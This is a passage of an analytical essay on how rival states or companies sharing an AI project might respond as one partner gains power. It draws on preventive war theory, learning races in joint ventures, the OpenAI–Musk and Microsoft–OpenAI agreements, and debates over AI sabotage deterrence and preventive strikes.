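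Real leaders may have shorter horizons than the model assumes. Levy notes that elected leaders bear the political consequences of a war they start, while most of the harm from decline will fall on their successors. The same could be true of a chief executive who expects to leave in two years. But psychologists have found that people take bigger risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain, and that they discount future losses less than future gains. Both tendencies would make A more willing to gamble.

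### Missing cases and false motives

The historical record leaves out many cases where the parties solved the commitment problem. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, shows that in a model with full information, shifting power never leads to war if the two sides can negotiate over the sources of power. A rising state may accept a demilitarised zone or give up a weapons programme so that its rival has no reason to attack. Its power then does not rise as far as it could have, so a researcher looking for large shifts will miss the case.

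These missing cases make peace look rarer than it was. If Allison's team had overlooked only twelve rivalries that the parties settled peacefully, the rate of war would fall from 75% to 43%. A and B could still have reason to worry even if the rate of war were low. If rising states kept the peace by limiting themselves, B might have to do the same, and Chadefaux expects wars where negotiations over such limits are impossible or too burdensome.

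The motives governments give for war are no more reliable, and a researcher who trusts them will count too many preventive wars. According to a Carnegie Council essay, attackers always describe their wars as preventive or preemptive, and nearly all believe they are acting in self-defence. Sweden's king presented the invasion of 1630 this way. In 2003, American leaders relied on public fear of an Iraqi nuclear weapon.

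Preventive wars can also be mistaken for other kinds. A government that wants to stop a rival's rise may wait for a border incident and then say the war is about the border. Levy deals with this by treating prevention as one motive among several instead of sorting wars into preventive and other kinds. Levy can think of no war in which the preventive motive was enough by itself.

### Is there a base rate?

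No figure from this research can be used as the probability that A will attack or leave when B gains on it. Allison's 75% is the least suitable, even though it is the most famous. Lindley's 29% is a share of wars, not of power shifts.

MacDonald and Parent's cases come closest to a base rate for great powers. Between three and seven of their eighteen declining powers did not retrench. If all of those, and no others, had attacked the rising power, the rate would be between 17% and 39%. The true rate is probably well below that, since a power that does not retrench may carry on as before. It therefore seems reasonable to expect no attack during ordinary, gradual decline unless there is a particular reason to fear one.

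The risk of a first strike is higher when capability jumps suddenly. The record of nuclear programmes suggests that it also depends on whether the two sides are already enemies and whether a limited strike would work. There are too few cases to estimate the risk as a percentage.

All of these figures are also about war, which is A's most expensive option. A company can leave a joint AI project by paying for lawyers and a new data centre, so it would probably leave far more readily than a state would go to war.

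## Joint ventures in which one partner learns faster

Companies form alliances with competitors far more often than great powers go to war, so alliances offer many more cases in which one side of a bargain grows stronger. The change often comes from learning. Suppose one firm knows how to make a product, another knows how to sell it in a certain country, and they set up a joint venture. If one firm learns the other's skill first, it needs its partner less and can demand better terms or leave. Business scholars call this a learning race. B won such a race in the earlier example, because it learned more than A did from running the shared AI and could then demand 85 out of 100.

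### Using a partner's skill and acquiring it

The idea owes much to *Competition for competence and interpartner learning within international strategic alliances* (Hamel, 1991). Hamel examined nine international alliances in detail and found that some partners learned better than others, which changed their relative bargaining power. In one case, an American industrial firm had worked with a Japanese firm for twenty years and was now competing with it outside Japan. An executive at the American firm said, "They learned the business from us, mastered our process technology."

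Mowery, Oxley and Silverman (1996), in *Strategic Alliances and Interfirm Knowledge Transfer*, highlight Hamel's distinction between gaining access to a partner's skill and internalising it. The distinction also matters for a shared AI, because a principal whose engineers have learned to train such systems keeps that knowledge whatever happens to the agreement, while one that can only send requests to the system is left with nothing when its access ends.

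*Knowledge, bargaining power, and the instability of international joint ventures* (Inkpen and Beamish, 1997) uses the same idea to explain why such ventures are so unstable. A foreign firm often takes a local partner because it doesn't know the local market. Once it has learned enough, it no longer depends on the partner, and the original bargain is obsolete.

This is a theoretical framework, and Hamel's nine cases can't show how common the problem is. Other writers went on to rank whole countries by how well their firms learn from partners, which Mowery and colleagues criticized as "extraordinarily broad generalizations from minimal evidence".

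### Why some partners race

Khanna, Gulati and Nohria (1998) explain in *The dynamics of learning alliances* why partners in the same alliance may put different amounts of effort into learning. All partners share the alliance's common benefits, but only some receive private benefits, such as a firm that applies what it has learned to its other businesses. Competition is most severe when a firm's private benefits are large compared with its common benefits.

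Suppose a venture will bring each partner 20 in common benefits. B has many other businesses and could earn another 60 by using what it learns there, while A has almost no other business and could earn only 5. The ratio of private to common benefits is 3 for B and 0.25 for A. B therefore has more to gain from learning quickly than from making the venture succeed, while the reverse is true for A. Khanna and colleagues use the term "relative scope" for how much of a firm's business the alliance covers. A principal of a shared AI that also runs a cloud business, a chip company or an army would have many outside uses for its engineers' new skills.

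*A note on the dynamics of learning alliances* (2000) objects that the framework relies on simple economic models and is somewhat disconnected from how firms manage alliances. The framework also needs refining because some private benefits do no harm. If B can use its new skills elsewhere while staying in the alliance, it has more reason to stay, and A may lose nothing. Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi (2020), in *Knowledge sharing in alliances and alliance portfolios*, therefore focus on what a partner could gain from its new knowledge only by leaving. The option to leave improves that partner's terms even if it stays.

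In their model, two firms first decide whether to share knowledge and then bargain over the results. Let V be the value of the finished project and I the total cost of sharing, which they split evenly. M_A′ and M_B′ are what A and B could each get alone after sharing, and both get 0 if they never share. They divide the surplus equally, so A ends up with

M_A′ + ½(V − M_A′ − M_B′) − ½I

A shares its knowledge only if this is at least 0. If B is the one that gains more strength, the condition becomes

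V − I ≥ M_B′ − M_A′

The bargain fails unless the net gain from sharing is at least as large as the gap that sharing opens between the two firms' positions. Powell similarly compares a shift in power with a surplus to determine when a bargain fails. Here, though, the bargain can fail even if there are no later periods.

Suppose V is 100 and I is 20. After sharing, B could get 90 alone and A nothing. That leaves a surplus of 10 to split, and A's half doesn't cover its cost of 10, so A refuses to share and they lose a net gain of 80. B can't easily solve this by paying A in advance, because A could take the money and hold back the useful parts of what it knows. Arora and colleagues assume that no court can check whether A has done its best to pass on its knowledge.

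### Choosing to learn less

B might do better by limiting its own learning. If B could get only 70 alone after sharing, A would receive 15, which is more than its cost of 10, so A would agree. B would then get 70 + 15 − 10 = 75, compared with nothing if A refuses.

Arora and colleagues find several companies that seem to behave this way. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, sometimes sets up internal firewalls so that what it learns from a partner doesn't reach its teams working on similar technology. Toyota separated its purchasing department from the consultants who help suppliers improve, so that suppliers could accept help without fearing that Toyota would demand lower prices. Toyota also taught its production methods to General Motors, a competitor.

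Such restraint makes sense because a firm that expects to lose a learning race has little reason to enter it. Arora and colleagues cite evidence that few firms treat their alliances as races, even when learning is an important goal. *The Interorganizational Learning Dilemma* describes how a firm that shares openly risks being exploited by its partner, while partners that both try to learn more than they teach produce less knowledge together. The alliance's success therefore depends a lot on how the partners manage their joint learning.

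Arora and colleagues accept that Cisco could remove a firewall after an alliance ended and then use whatever its staff had learned, but they say the firewall still protects the partner by delaying that use. A year's delay might be enough in networking equipment if the partner could release its own product in the meantime. The same delay would be worth less to A if B could use the year to train a much stronger AI.

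Without such restraint, the weaker partner may stay in the alliance and hold back its knowledge. Nypro, a plastics company, worked with Vistakon, a division of Johnson & Johnson, to develop moulds for disposable contact lenses. Nypro's senior managers resisted attempts to combine the two engineering teams more fully. They feared that Vistakon's engineers might take Nypro's secrets to its competitors, and that Vistakon might develop another way to make lenses and would demand better terms in later supply contracts.

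SEMATECH, a research consortium of American chipmakers, planned to develop a complete manufacturing process, but its members were reluctant to share their most valuable methods. The consortium survived by moving to less sensitive work. A shared AI could decline in the same way. A might keep its seat on the board and pay its share but withhold its best data and send its second-best engineers, and a count of formal exits would not show the decline.

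### What larger samples show

To test whether alliance partners learn from each other, Mowery and colleagues used patent citations to measure how much the partners' technology overlapped before and after the alliance. If firms use alliances mainly to absorb each other's skills, the overlap should grow. It grew in some alliances, but in a substantial number the partners' technology became less alike.

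Those partners had probably specialised. One firm might design a chip while another manufactures it, and each needs to know only enough about the other's work to coordinate. Such partners may come to depend on each other more as the alliance goes on, the opposite of what happens in a learning race. However, patents are an imperfect measure, and they would have missed much of what worried Nypro because it kept many of its process improvements as trade secrets.

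The same study found that partners passed more technology to each other when their alliance included shared ownership. Companies often use shared ownership to give partners a common interest and more control over how they use each other's technology. If shared ownership also helps B learn faster, a stake in the joint company could reassure A about its income while weakening A's position in the next negotiation.

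*Learning from competing partners* (Dussauge, Garrette and Mitchell, 2000) compared the outcomes of alliances between competitors in Europe, North America and Asia. In a link alliance, the partners contribute different capabilities, such as a design from one and a sales network from the other. In a scale alliance, they contribute similar ones, such as factories. Link alliances were more likely to be reorganised, or taken over by one partner, while scale alliances more often continued without major changes.

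This fits the learning race, since partners with different skills have more to learn from each other. But Dussauge and colleagues treated the outcomes as signs of learning, so their study can't establish that learning caused them. Partners with different skills might reorganise more often simply because their markets change in different ways. The study also found that both kinds of alliance were equally likely to shut down, and at similar ages. If learning does upset the bargain, the partners usually seem to change the terms or buy each other out before closing the venture.

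*Asymmetric performance*, a study of 135 alliances between competing car makers from 1966 to 1995, gives more direct evidence that the balance between partners shifts. It found that link alliances changed the partners' relative market shares more than scale alliances did. Firms seem to know about the risk. In *Alliances With Competitors*, Garrette, Dussauge and Mitchell found that firms are more likely to choose strong protection for their know-how in link alliances. Without that protection, the difference between the two types of alliance might have been larger.

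A shared AI would resemble a link alliance if A supplied chips and data and B supplied researchers. It would be closer to a scale alliance if each brought its own chips and researchers. The second arrangement is probably safer for A, but it may be less useful, because the main reason to share an AI may be that each side has something the other lacks.

### When ending a venture is not a failure

The number of closed ventures is a poor measure of how many bargains failed. Hamel concludes that stability and longevity may be the wrong measures of success. The American firm's twenty-year alliance would count as very stable, yet its executive thought it had created a competitor. A venture that closed after three years could have served both partners well if it finished its product.

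Inkpen and Beamish avoid part of this problem by counting a major change as instability only if it is unplanned and premature for at least one partner. By that definition, a venture that ends on an agreed date is stable, but one that B meant to leave from the start is unstable if A expected it to continue. To apply the definition, a researcher would have to find out what each partner had planned, and a partner that has just lost a negotiation may prefer to say the result was planned.

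Arora and colleagues give another reason not to treat every early end as a failure. In the example where A refused to share, the finished project was certain to be worth 100. Suppose instead that it is equally likely to be worth 40 or 160, and the partners will learn which only after sharing. If it is worth 40, they do better to part, since B could get 90 alone. If it is worth 160, they continue and A gets half the surplus of 70, or 35. A's expected share is therefore 17.5, more than its cost of 10, so it now agrees to share. Half of such ventures would end early, even though both partners were right to start them.

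It would therefore help A to ask what it would still have after a shared AI project ended. If A still had its own trained staff, its own chips and a copy of the latest model, it might not mind B leaving.

### The OpenAI founders, 2017–2018

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose founders included Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. In 2017 they concluded that they would need billions of dollars for computing and began to discuss a for-profit company. During a lawsuit with Musk, OpenAI (2024) published its own selection of emails from these talks. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* also quotes the central email, from the court case.

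In September 2017 Musk proposed to appoint four directors, while Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would hold three seats. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company" but that this would change quickly as the board grew to twelve or sixteen members. At sixteen, he expected to have about a quarter of the influence. But all but one of the existing directors would have to agree to add another, so if Musk changed his mind, his four appointees could stop the board from growing and keep his influence from shrinking.

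Sutskever and Brockman raised almost exactly the problem that Fearon and Powell describe. Musk had said that he didn't want to control the final AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that equals or surpasses people at most tasks). They feared that he would keep absolute control "despite current intent to the contrary" as the company came closer to building it. Musk had told them that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed, because the company would matter much more than any individual once it was on track to AGI. In the terms used here, they expected their disagreement payoff to fall as the stakes rose.

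The researchers feared that Musk would keep the company, but Musk had a commitment problem too, since he feared that they would take what they had built with his money and leave. Within minutes he replied that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others made a firm commitment to stay. Otherwise, he wrote, he was a fool "providing free funding for you to create a startup".

The talks collapsed that day. Musk then proposed making OpenAI part of his car company, Tesla, but the team did not want to work there. He resigned as co-chair in February 2018 and started a competing company, xAI, in 2023.

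Private information was a cause along with shifting power. Sutskever and Brockman also wrote that they couldn't understand why Altman wanted to be chief executive and that his stated reasons had changed. They were willing to give up their equity and make themselves easy to dismiss, so better pay would not have saved the deal. They wanted a structure in which nobody could take sole control. Their demand concerned how control could change later, and Fearon's model suggests those terms can matter more than the initial shares.

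The court case did not settle who had betrayed whom. Musk, who had put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years, accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business for their own benefit. According to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026), he asked for $150 billion to go to a charitable trust and for OpenAI to undo its for-profit structure. He also accused Microsoft of helping OpenAI break its obligations.

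Elon Musk's three-week trial against OpenAI in Oakland ended on May 18, 2026. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the nine jurors took two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft.

The jurors answered only questions about the deadline and did not decide whether the founders' early messages had created a binding charitable trust, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). Musk announced an appeal. OpenAI accuses him in *The truth Elon left out* of quoting selectively from Brockman's journal, so the two sides still disagree about what they agreed in 2017.

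### Microsoft, OpenAI and the AGI clause

Microsoft has invested in OpenAI since 2019. It received exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and OpenAI had to sell programmers access to its models only through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Both exclusive arrangements were to last until OpenAI reached AGI.

This clause created a sudden shift in power of the kind that worried Fearon. Microsoft would lose its exclusivity just when that exclusivity had become most valuable, and OpenAI, which would benefit, was the party that would declare that AGI had been reached. There is no agreed test for AGI, so OpenAI might have been tempted to declare it early, and Microsoft would have had good reason to dispute the declaration.

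In October 2025, the two companies revised their agreement in ways that made the jump less abrupt (Microsoft, 2025). An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 and include models built after AGI. Microsoft could also pursue AGI on its own or with other partners, though if it used OpenAI's technology to do so before a declaration, it would face limits on computing power. OpenAI gained the right to develop some products with other companies, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing.

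The agreement gave Microsoft longer rights to OpenAI's models, including their weights, than to its confidential research methods. The rights to the methods would end in 2030, or earlier if the panel verified AGI. After that, Microsoft could still use the models but could no longer learn how OpenAI built new ones, which is close to Hamel's distinction between using a skill and acquiring it.

After the reorganisation, Microsoft also held about 27% of OpenAI's for-profit company, a stake worth around $135 billion. If that share stayed the same, every $100 billion added to OpenAI's value would add about $27 billion to the value of Microsoft's stake. Microsoft could therefore lose bargaining power as OpenAI grew and still profit from that growth.

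In February 2026 the companies said they had not changed their definition of AGI or their process for deciding when it had arrived. Two months later they amended the agreement again (OpenAI, 2026).

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Through 2032, with exclusivity until AGI | Through 2032, non-exclusive |
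| Programmers' access to OpenAI's models | Only through Azure until AGI | Through any cloud provider |
| Microsoft's revenue payments to OpenAI | A share of revenue | None |

The payments are now "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison (2026) takes this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports the same. The deal now relies on fixed dates and a cap, so the companies no longer need to agree that AGI has arrived, which they might never have done.

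These changes look much like the gradual concessions in Fearon's model. OpenAI grew stronger and won more freedom in two steps, and Microsoft accepted each step without ending the partnership. But Microsoft may also have wanted some of that freedom, because it can now build AI without OpenAI. Both companies announced the changes as good for everyone, and their statements don't show what either had threatened. If the licence simply expires in 2032, that planned end shouldn't count as a collapse.

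### What courts can enforce

Microsoft could accept fixed dates partly because it could sue if OpenAI stopped paying before 2030. A court can read a date, a percentage and a cap, and can order a company to pay, but states mostly lack this protection.

Knowledge is harder to protect. In June 2026 a federal judge dismissed a lawsuit in which xAI accused OpenAI of stealing its trade secrets. *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the judge found xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to take them. xAI appealed in July (MLex, *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). The dismissal shows that hiring a rival's engineer is not enough by itself to make a company liable, though trade-secret law may still offer some protection. B could learn a great deal from A's staff without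 doing anything a court would punish.

Courts are also slow. More than eight years passed between Musk's resignation and the verdict, and a missed deadline then decided the case. Even with a strong claim, A might not get a ruling before B trained its next model.

A weaker partner may also start with a poor contract. *Alliance Dynamics for Entrepreneurial Firms* argues that small firms tend to invest heavily in a particular alliance without enough contractual protection, and their partners can then force them to renegotiate. Arora and colleagues conclude that contracts and shared ownership solve the problem of shifting bargaining power only under strict conditions.

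Company alliances are therefore a useful but uneven guide to what states would do. Learning can upset a bargain between companies even when both can go to court, so it could upset one between states more easily. But the frequency of corporate break-ups is almost no guide to the risk of war, which is far more destructive. Companies can also own shares in one another, as Microsoft does with its 27% stake in OpenAI. Governments can't, but they can own a company together, as the members of the satellite organisation Intelsat did.

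Nypro and the SEMATECH members withheld knowledge, which requires neither a court nor an army, so their behaviour is probably the most applicable to states sharing an AI. Such states could start withholding knowledge long before they considered leaving. The independent panel in the October 2025 agreement is less applicable because, although two states could copy it, the weaker one would usually have no way to enforce a ruling that the stronger one must keep sharing its models.

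## What a principal could do when a shared AI favours its rival

A principal, A, that sees a shared AI strengthening its rival could do more than withhold knowledge. Roughly from least to most drastic, it could demand new terms, hold back chips or data, build a separate AI in secret, leave openly, disable the shared system, or use force.

We can compare these options using the earlier example, in which a shared AI is worth 100 a year. A gets 55 this year, but from next year B will be able to take all but 15. With δ = 0.9, a yearly amount that starts next year and continues forever is worth nine times that amount now, so staying is worth 55 + 9 × 15 = 190 to A. The table compares this with A's other options, using made-up but plausible numbers. It leaves out force because its value depends mostly on how the war goes.

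| What A does | What happens | Worth to A |
|---|---|---|
| Stays | A gets 55 this year and 15 a year after that | 190 |
| Demands new terms | B gives A all of this year's 100 | 235 |
| Holds back chips or data | Output falls to 80 for two years, and B's rise comes a year later | 205 |
| Builds a separate AI | It costs 5 a year and would give A 25 a year alone | 230 |
| Leaves | A gets 40 this year and 25 a year after that | 265 |
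| Leaves | A gets 40 this year and 10 a year after that | 130 |
| Disables the system | A gets 40 a year for two years, then 10 | 157 |
| Disables the system | A gets 40 a year for five years, then 10 | 223 |

### Getting more out of staying

A gives up almost nothing by asking for new terms, and B has good reason to agree. If B hands over all of this year's 100 and takes 85 a year afterwards, it gets 765 in total. If A left, B would get 30 this year and at most 60 a year after that, for a total of at most 570. B might still refuse if it doubted that A would leave. It might also prepare to lock A out, because a partner that asks for more may already be thinking about leaving.

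What A can get by asking depends on what it could earn alone. If A could earn more than about 17 a year alone, starting next year, it does better to leave than to stay on the old terms. If B gives A all of the first year's benefits, that threshold rises to about 22. If A could earn more than that, B would have to borrow to keep A, or give it something that limits B's own rise, such as a working copy of the AI.

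Holding back chips or data does more damage, because the shared AI gets worse for both. A gains from this only if it slows B down. In the table, A loses 11 a year for two years and gains one more year before B can squeeze it. A would still gain overall if the project lost a third of its output in those two years, so even a short delay to B could tempt A to do a lot of harm. B could respond by holding back its own engineers or finding chips elsewhere. Chips give A more lasting leverage than data, since A can stop lending chips at any time but can't take back data that B has copied.

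Miles Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests making countries' access to the newest chips depend on meeting agreed safety standards. A country that broke the standards could lose its chip imports or have its chips switched off remotely. Brundage thinks such rules are more credible when the penalties increase in steps and everyone knows what triggers each step. Penalties designed this way would also help partners who share an AI. If their agreement sets B's penalty for a missed audit at a tenth of its computing time, B can tell that a cut of that size is the penalty and not the start of a break-up.

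A separate AI improves A's terms differently, by giving A a fallback. In the table, it guarantees A 25 a year alone, so B can no longer leave A with 15. On those numbers, the backup is worth having if it costs less than 9 a year. But B will offer better terms only if it knows about the backup, so A eventually has to reveal it. Until then, B might discover the backup while it is still too weak to use and lock A out of the shared system. If the agreement openly allowed a backup, that would remove this risk and spare B the kind of suspicion that Debs and Monteiro describe.

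### What a leaver could build alone

If A left openly, the cooperation that made the shared AI worth 100 would end, and A and B would start with 70 a year between them. B could keep its copy of the model, hire some of A's staff, and sue A for breaking the agreement. Leaving would still be worthwhile for A if it could keep at least about 17 of its 40 a year, or roughly two fifths.

A principal that left could start from an existing model, because some developers, including several in China, publish their models' weights for anyone to download. According to the research group Epoch AI, the United States led China in the most advanced models by a matter of months in September 2026. Chinese developers' published models therefore trail the best American ones by at least that much.

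A company that uses AI to write software or answer customers would probably keep much more than two fifths of the benefits with a model some months out of date, so it has little to fear from B and can bargain accordingly. A government that needs to defend its networks against B is worse off, because its defence depends on how its AI compares with B's. A government might also be unwilling to depend on a model from a rival country.

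A lag of months may understate how far behind A would be, because a shared AI could be well ahead of anything its developers' rivals have released. A would also need enough chips to run the model, and A's engineers would not learn how to train the next one by downloading it. The model's developer could stop publishing new versions. If AI progress speeds up, the same lag in months will mean a larger difference in ability.

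### Why cheap exit cuts both ways

Suppose published models guarantee that A can get 35 a year on its own, however strong B becomes. B then has to give A at least 35 a year. If B also gives A all of the first year's benefits, staying is worth 100 + 9 × 35 = 415 to A. Leaving is worth at most 400, which A gets if it can keep 40 a year forever. Without the published models, B's best offer was worth only 235, so A would have left if it could keep 40 a year. A good fallback can therefore give a declining party enough confidence to stay.

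However, the same fallback means that A and B lose less if they split. Once B can get 60 alone and A can get 35, sharing adds only 5 a year instead of 30. A quarrel over a board seat or a late audit could easily matter more than that to one of them. B also has less reason to hold back when it pushes for better terms.

The same warning follows from Powell's condition. When a break-up destroys a fifth of the benefits, a bargain between very patient parties can survive a rise of up to 0.25 in B's chance of prevailing. If good alternatives cut the loss to a tenth, the limit drops to about 0.11. Published models therefore make the bargain safer only if they reduce B's rise by more than they reduce the limit. They may well do so when B's strength comes from having the better model, since A can then download something close to it. They reduce B's rise much less when its strength comes from owning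 most of the chips. For companies, the likely result is more break-ups, each doing less harm.

### Disabling the shared system

If A expects B to keep rising after a split, it might consider disabling the system for both. A would lose its own share too, so the attempt makes sense only if it sets B back for a long time. In the example, A has to keep its 40 a year for almost three and a half years before it does better than it would have by staying, and any damages it owes B would lengthen that period. A delay of six months would help only if A could use the time to catch up.

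B can make such a delay less likely by keeping a copy that A can't reach. The copy is also a sensible precaution against accidents, but it lets B carry on alone, which is what A was afraid of. If A then demands control over every copy, B becomes dependent on A's goodwill.

A's threat to disable the system has the same weakness as the large threats that Schwarz and Sonin describe. B knows that A would suffer too, so B may not believe the threat.

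### Sabotage as a way to keep the peace

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, see the threat of sabotage as a source of stability between states with separate AIs. They expect states to sabotage any rival that tries to dominate AI alone, and call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Because they think sabotage would be relatively easy, they expect the threat to deter states from racing to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

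In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney breaks the argument into three claims for the case where the United States leads. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. If China does expect this, Delaney gives a 60% chance that it takes action that delays American AI by at least six months, and if it does so, a 60% chance that the United States backs down instead of risking a world war. The chance that all three claims hold is therefore about 25%.

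More worryingly, the same numbers imply a chance of about 17% (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China acts and the United States does not back down. In some of those cases the race would continue despite the sabotage, and in others there would be war. So about two in five times that China acted, a policy meant to prevent a dangerous race would have started a dangerous confrontation. These numbers are one researcher's guesses, but they show how much depends on whether the United States backs down.

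Delaney argues that the commitment problem is a reason to take the danger seriously, since earlier promises would hardly bind a state that had gained a decisive strategic advantage. But Delaney adds that a state with such an advantage may not be able to use it without serious losses. The United States might be sure of defeating China and still prefer not to, because it could lose some cities or miss out on trade. In the terms used here, A's later share might be well above zero even after B has won.

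In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr thinks the threat of sabotage is neither credible nor stabilising. Without nuclear weapons, neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland, and nobody could say exactly when a rival's progress justified an attack. Mazarr also thinks the comparison with nuclear weapons is backwards. Peace in the Cold War came from each side knowing that a first strike would not protect it from retaliation, whereas this scheme depends on strikes succeeding.

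That objection seems right, and Delaney's own list of policies supports it. Delaney says supporters of the scheme should oppose the strongest security for AI projects, so that rivals can see what is happening and interfere without an open attack. A government seems unlikely to leave its most valuable technology exposed for years. Mazarr would instead have both countries promise not to attack each other's AI and make their own systems hard to destroy. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also prefer resilience to winning the race or slowing it down.

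Delaney answers the objection that there is no clear point at which to attack. Russia doesn't know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but the uncertainty still makes it more careful. A state could also start with minor interference and leave time to negotiate. But the same vagueness would let the leading state expand in small steps, none of which seemed worth a crisis. Fearon's model of gradual concessions suggests that the expansion could continue for a long time.

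A formal model supports the prediction that states will sabotage each other more than the claim that sabotage will keep them safe. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts with the United States and China in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting against the other whatever the other does, although both would gain from cooperating. The two countries end up sabotaging each other, and adding repeated play, powerful new weapons or the option of a preemptive strike makes the outcome worse. Much of this follows from the choice of game, because a prisoner's dilemma assumes that each side benefits from sabotage. That assumption fails if the consequences of getting caught are severe enough. Root also finds that shared dangers, such as losing control of the AI, could give the two countries a reason to cooperate.

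### When leaders might use force

The case for attacking B depends heavily on what A's leaders expect from peace. Suppose an attack would stop B's rise for good. In the example, this would raise what A can expect from 190 to 400, a gain of 210. If A would lose 10,000 in the same units in a nuclear war, the attack makes sense only if the chance of starting one is below about 2%. But if A's leaders were certain that B would one day destroy their state, they might count that as a loss of 10,000 too, and almost any risk of nuclear war short of certainty would then look acceptable.

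Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, conclude that a preventive war is unlikely in absolute terms. Clark (2025), who quotes their paper at length in *Import AI 430*, writes that the probability depends on the kind of power shift leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. Before attacking, leaders would have to believe that AI will shift power decisively and permanently, that this will leave them at the mercy of enemies who want to destroy them, and that they can prevent it by force without starting a general war.

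Few leaders are likely to hold all three beliefs at once. Even if a leader had a 50% chance of holding each one, and the beliefs were unrelated, all three would coincide only one time in eight. They probably are related, since a leader who expects the worst from AI may also expect the worst from a rival. But the belief that an attack would stay limited doesn't fit easily with the others, because an enemy intent on destroying you is unlikely to accept the loss of its best weapon without fighting back.

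Burdette and Demelash also find that states are more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. This is likely because a state that already has the technology can expect its attack to succeed. So if B gained sole control of a shared AI and A left to build a competing system, B might be the one to consider striking.

Beliefs about AI affect how people want to respond to it. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants advised the American government after the arrival of AGI. Those who thought that being first would bring a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's usual procedures. Those procedures give officials time to object, so skipping them would remove one of the safeguards against a mistaken attack. Clark points out that teaching leaders how powerful AI may become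 could itself make war more likely.

Public discussion of force has already begun. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes's report for the Washington think tank, considers how AGI could affect competition between the United States and China. 蕃新聞's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026), an article on a Taiwanese news site, describes the argument that followed. Stokes wants the United States to rehearse how and when it might stop China from reaching AGI first, with options from diplomacy to strikes on data centres, and admits that such strikes could lead to full-scale war. William Hartung, an arms analyst, called the idea extremely reckless. Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, wrote that China should treat a strike as a declaration of war and retaliate against the American mainland.

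Hu does not set Chinese policy and said the aim was to deter an attack. Still, a leader hoping to keep a strike limited would have to consider that kind of reaction.

### Would nuclear weapons still deter?

Fearon's essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues gives the best reason to doubt that AI will lead to war between nuclear powers. To escape retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy nearly all of a rival's submarines, mobile launchers and hidden bombs at once, or stop everything that survived. Thousands of steps would have to go right the first time, without rehearsal. The defender could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or choose its moves at random, and even a superintelligent AI can't predict a coin toss without the necessary information. A near-perfect missile shield would only encourage rivals to deliver their bombs some other way.

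Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting some risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can win the auction if it cares more about the outcome. Nuclear weapons therefore reduce A's reason to attack, because B can't simply dictate terms on matters vital to A. They also make attacking B more dangerous.

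However, nuclear weapons protect A's territory much better than they protect its share of an AI. No government could credibly threaten nuclear war over a model that its partner had retrained without permission. A might therefore be safe from invasion and still gradually lose its influence over the AI.

Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection, points out a different gap. Leaders act on what they believe, so a false belief that a rival is about to escape retaliation could be enough to cause an attack. Many forms of interference with an AI project would also need few resources and be hard to trace. Even a small chance of success may then be tempting, and the victim would struggle to retaliate without knowing who was responsible. So Fearon's argument is a reason to think open strikes are unlikely, but a much weaker reason to rule out covert interference. Mueller adds that China might prefer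 to let the United States reach AGI first, learn its methods by spying, and put the technology to better use, in which case sabotage would only delay something China hoped to copy.

Rendall and colleagues give reasons for and against expecting a state to go to war over a rival's AI. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not eliminate the rival's programme, and it is hard to picture a nuclear power going to war over an activity that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a state might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Taiwan also makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips, so fears about AI could help turn a crisis there into a war.

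The point about science fiction has weakened. American and Chinese officials were preparing formal talks on AI safety in September 2026, according to 蕃新聞, so both governments were taking advanced AI seriously. But the practical obstacles to a successful attack remain, and together with Fearon's argument they make a deliberate war over AI alone improbable. Covert interference is much more likely, as is a war over Taiwan with AI as one of several causes.

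### Partners and outside rivals

The debate over sabotage and preventive war concerns states with separate AI projects. A breach between partners who share a project is probably much more likely than either, because A can break an agreement without attacking anyone.

As a partner, A can slow B down by withdrawing its engineers or stopping its supply of chips, whereas an outsider would first have to gain access. These moves fall short of force, and A can undo most of them, which leaves time to negotiate. But B has the same kind of access and can harm A just as easily. If both rely on one data centre, A also can't attack it without losing its own AI.

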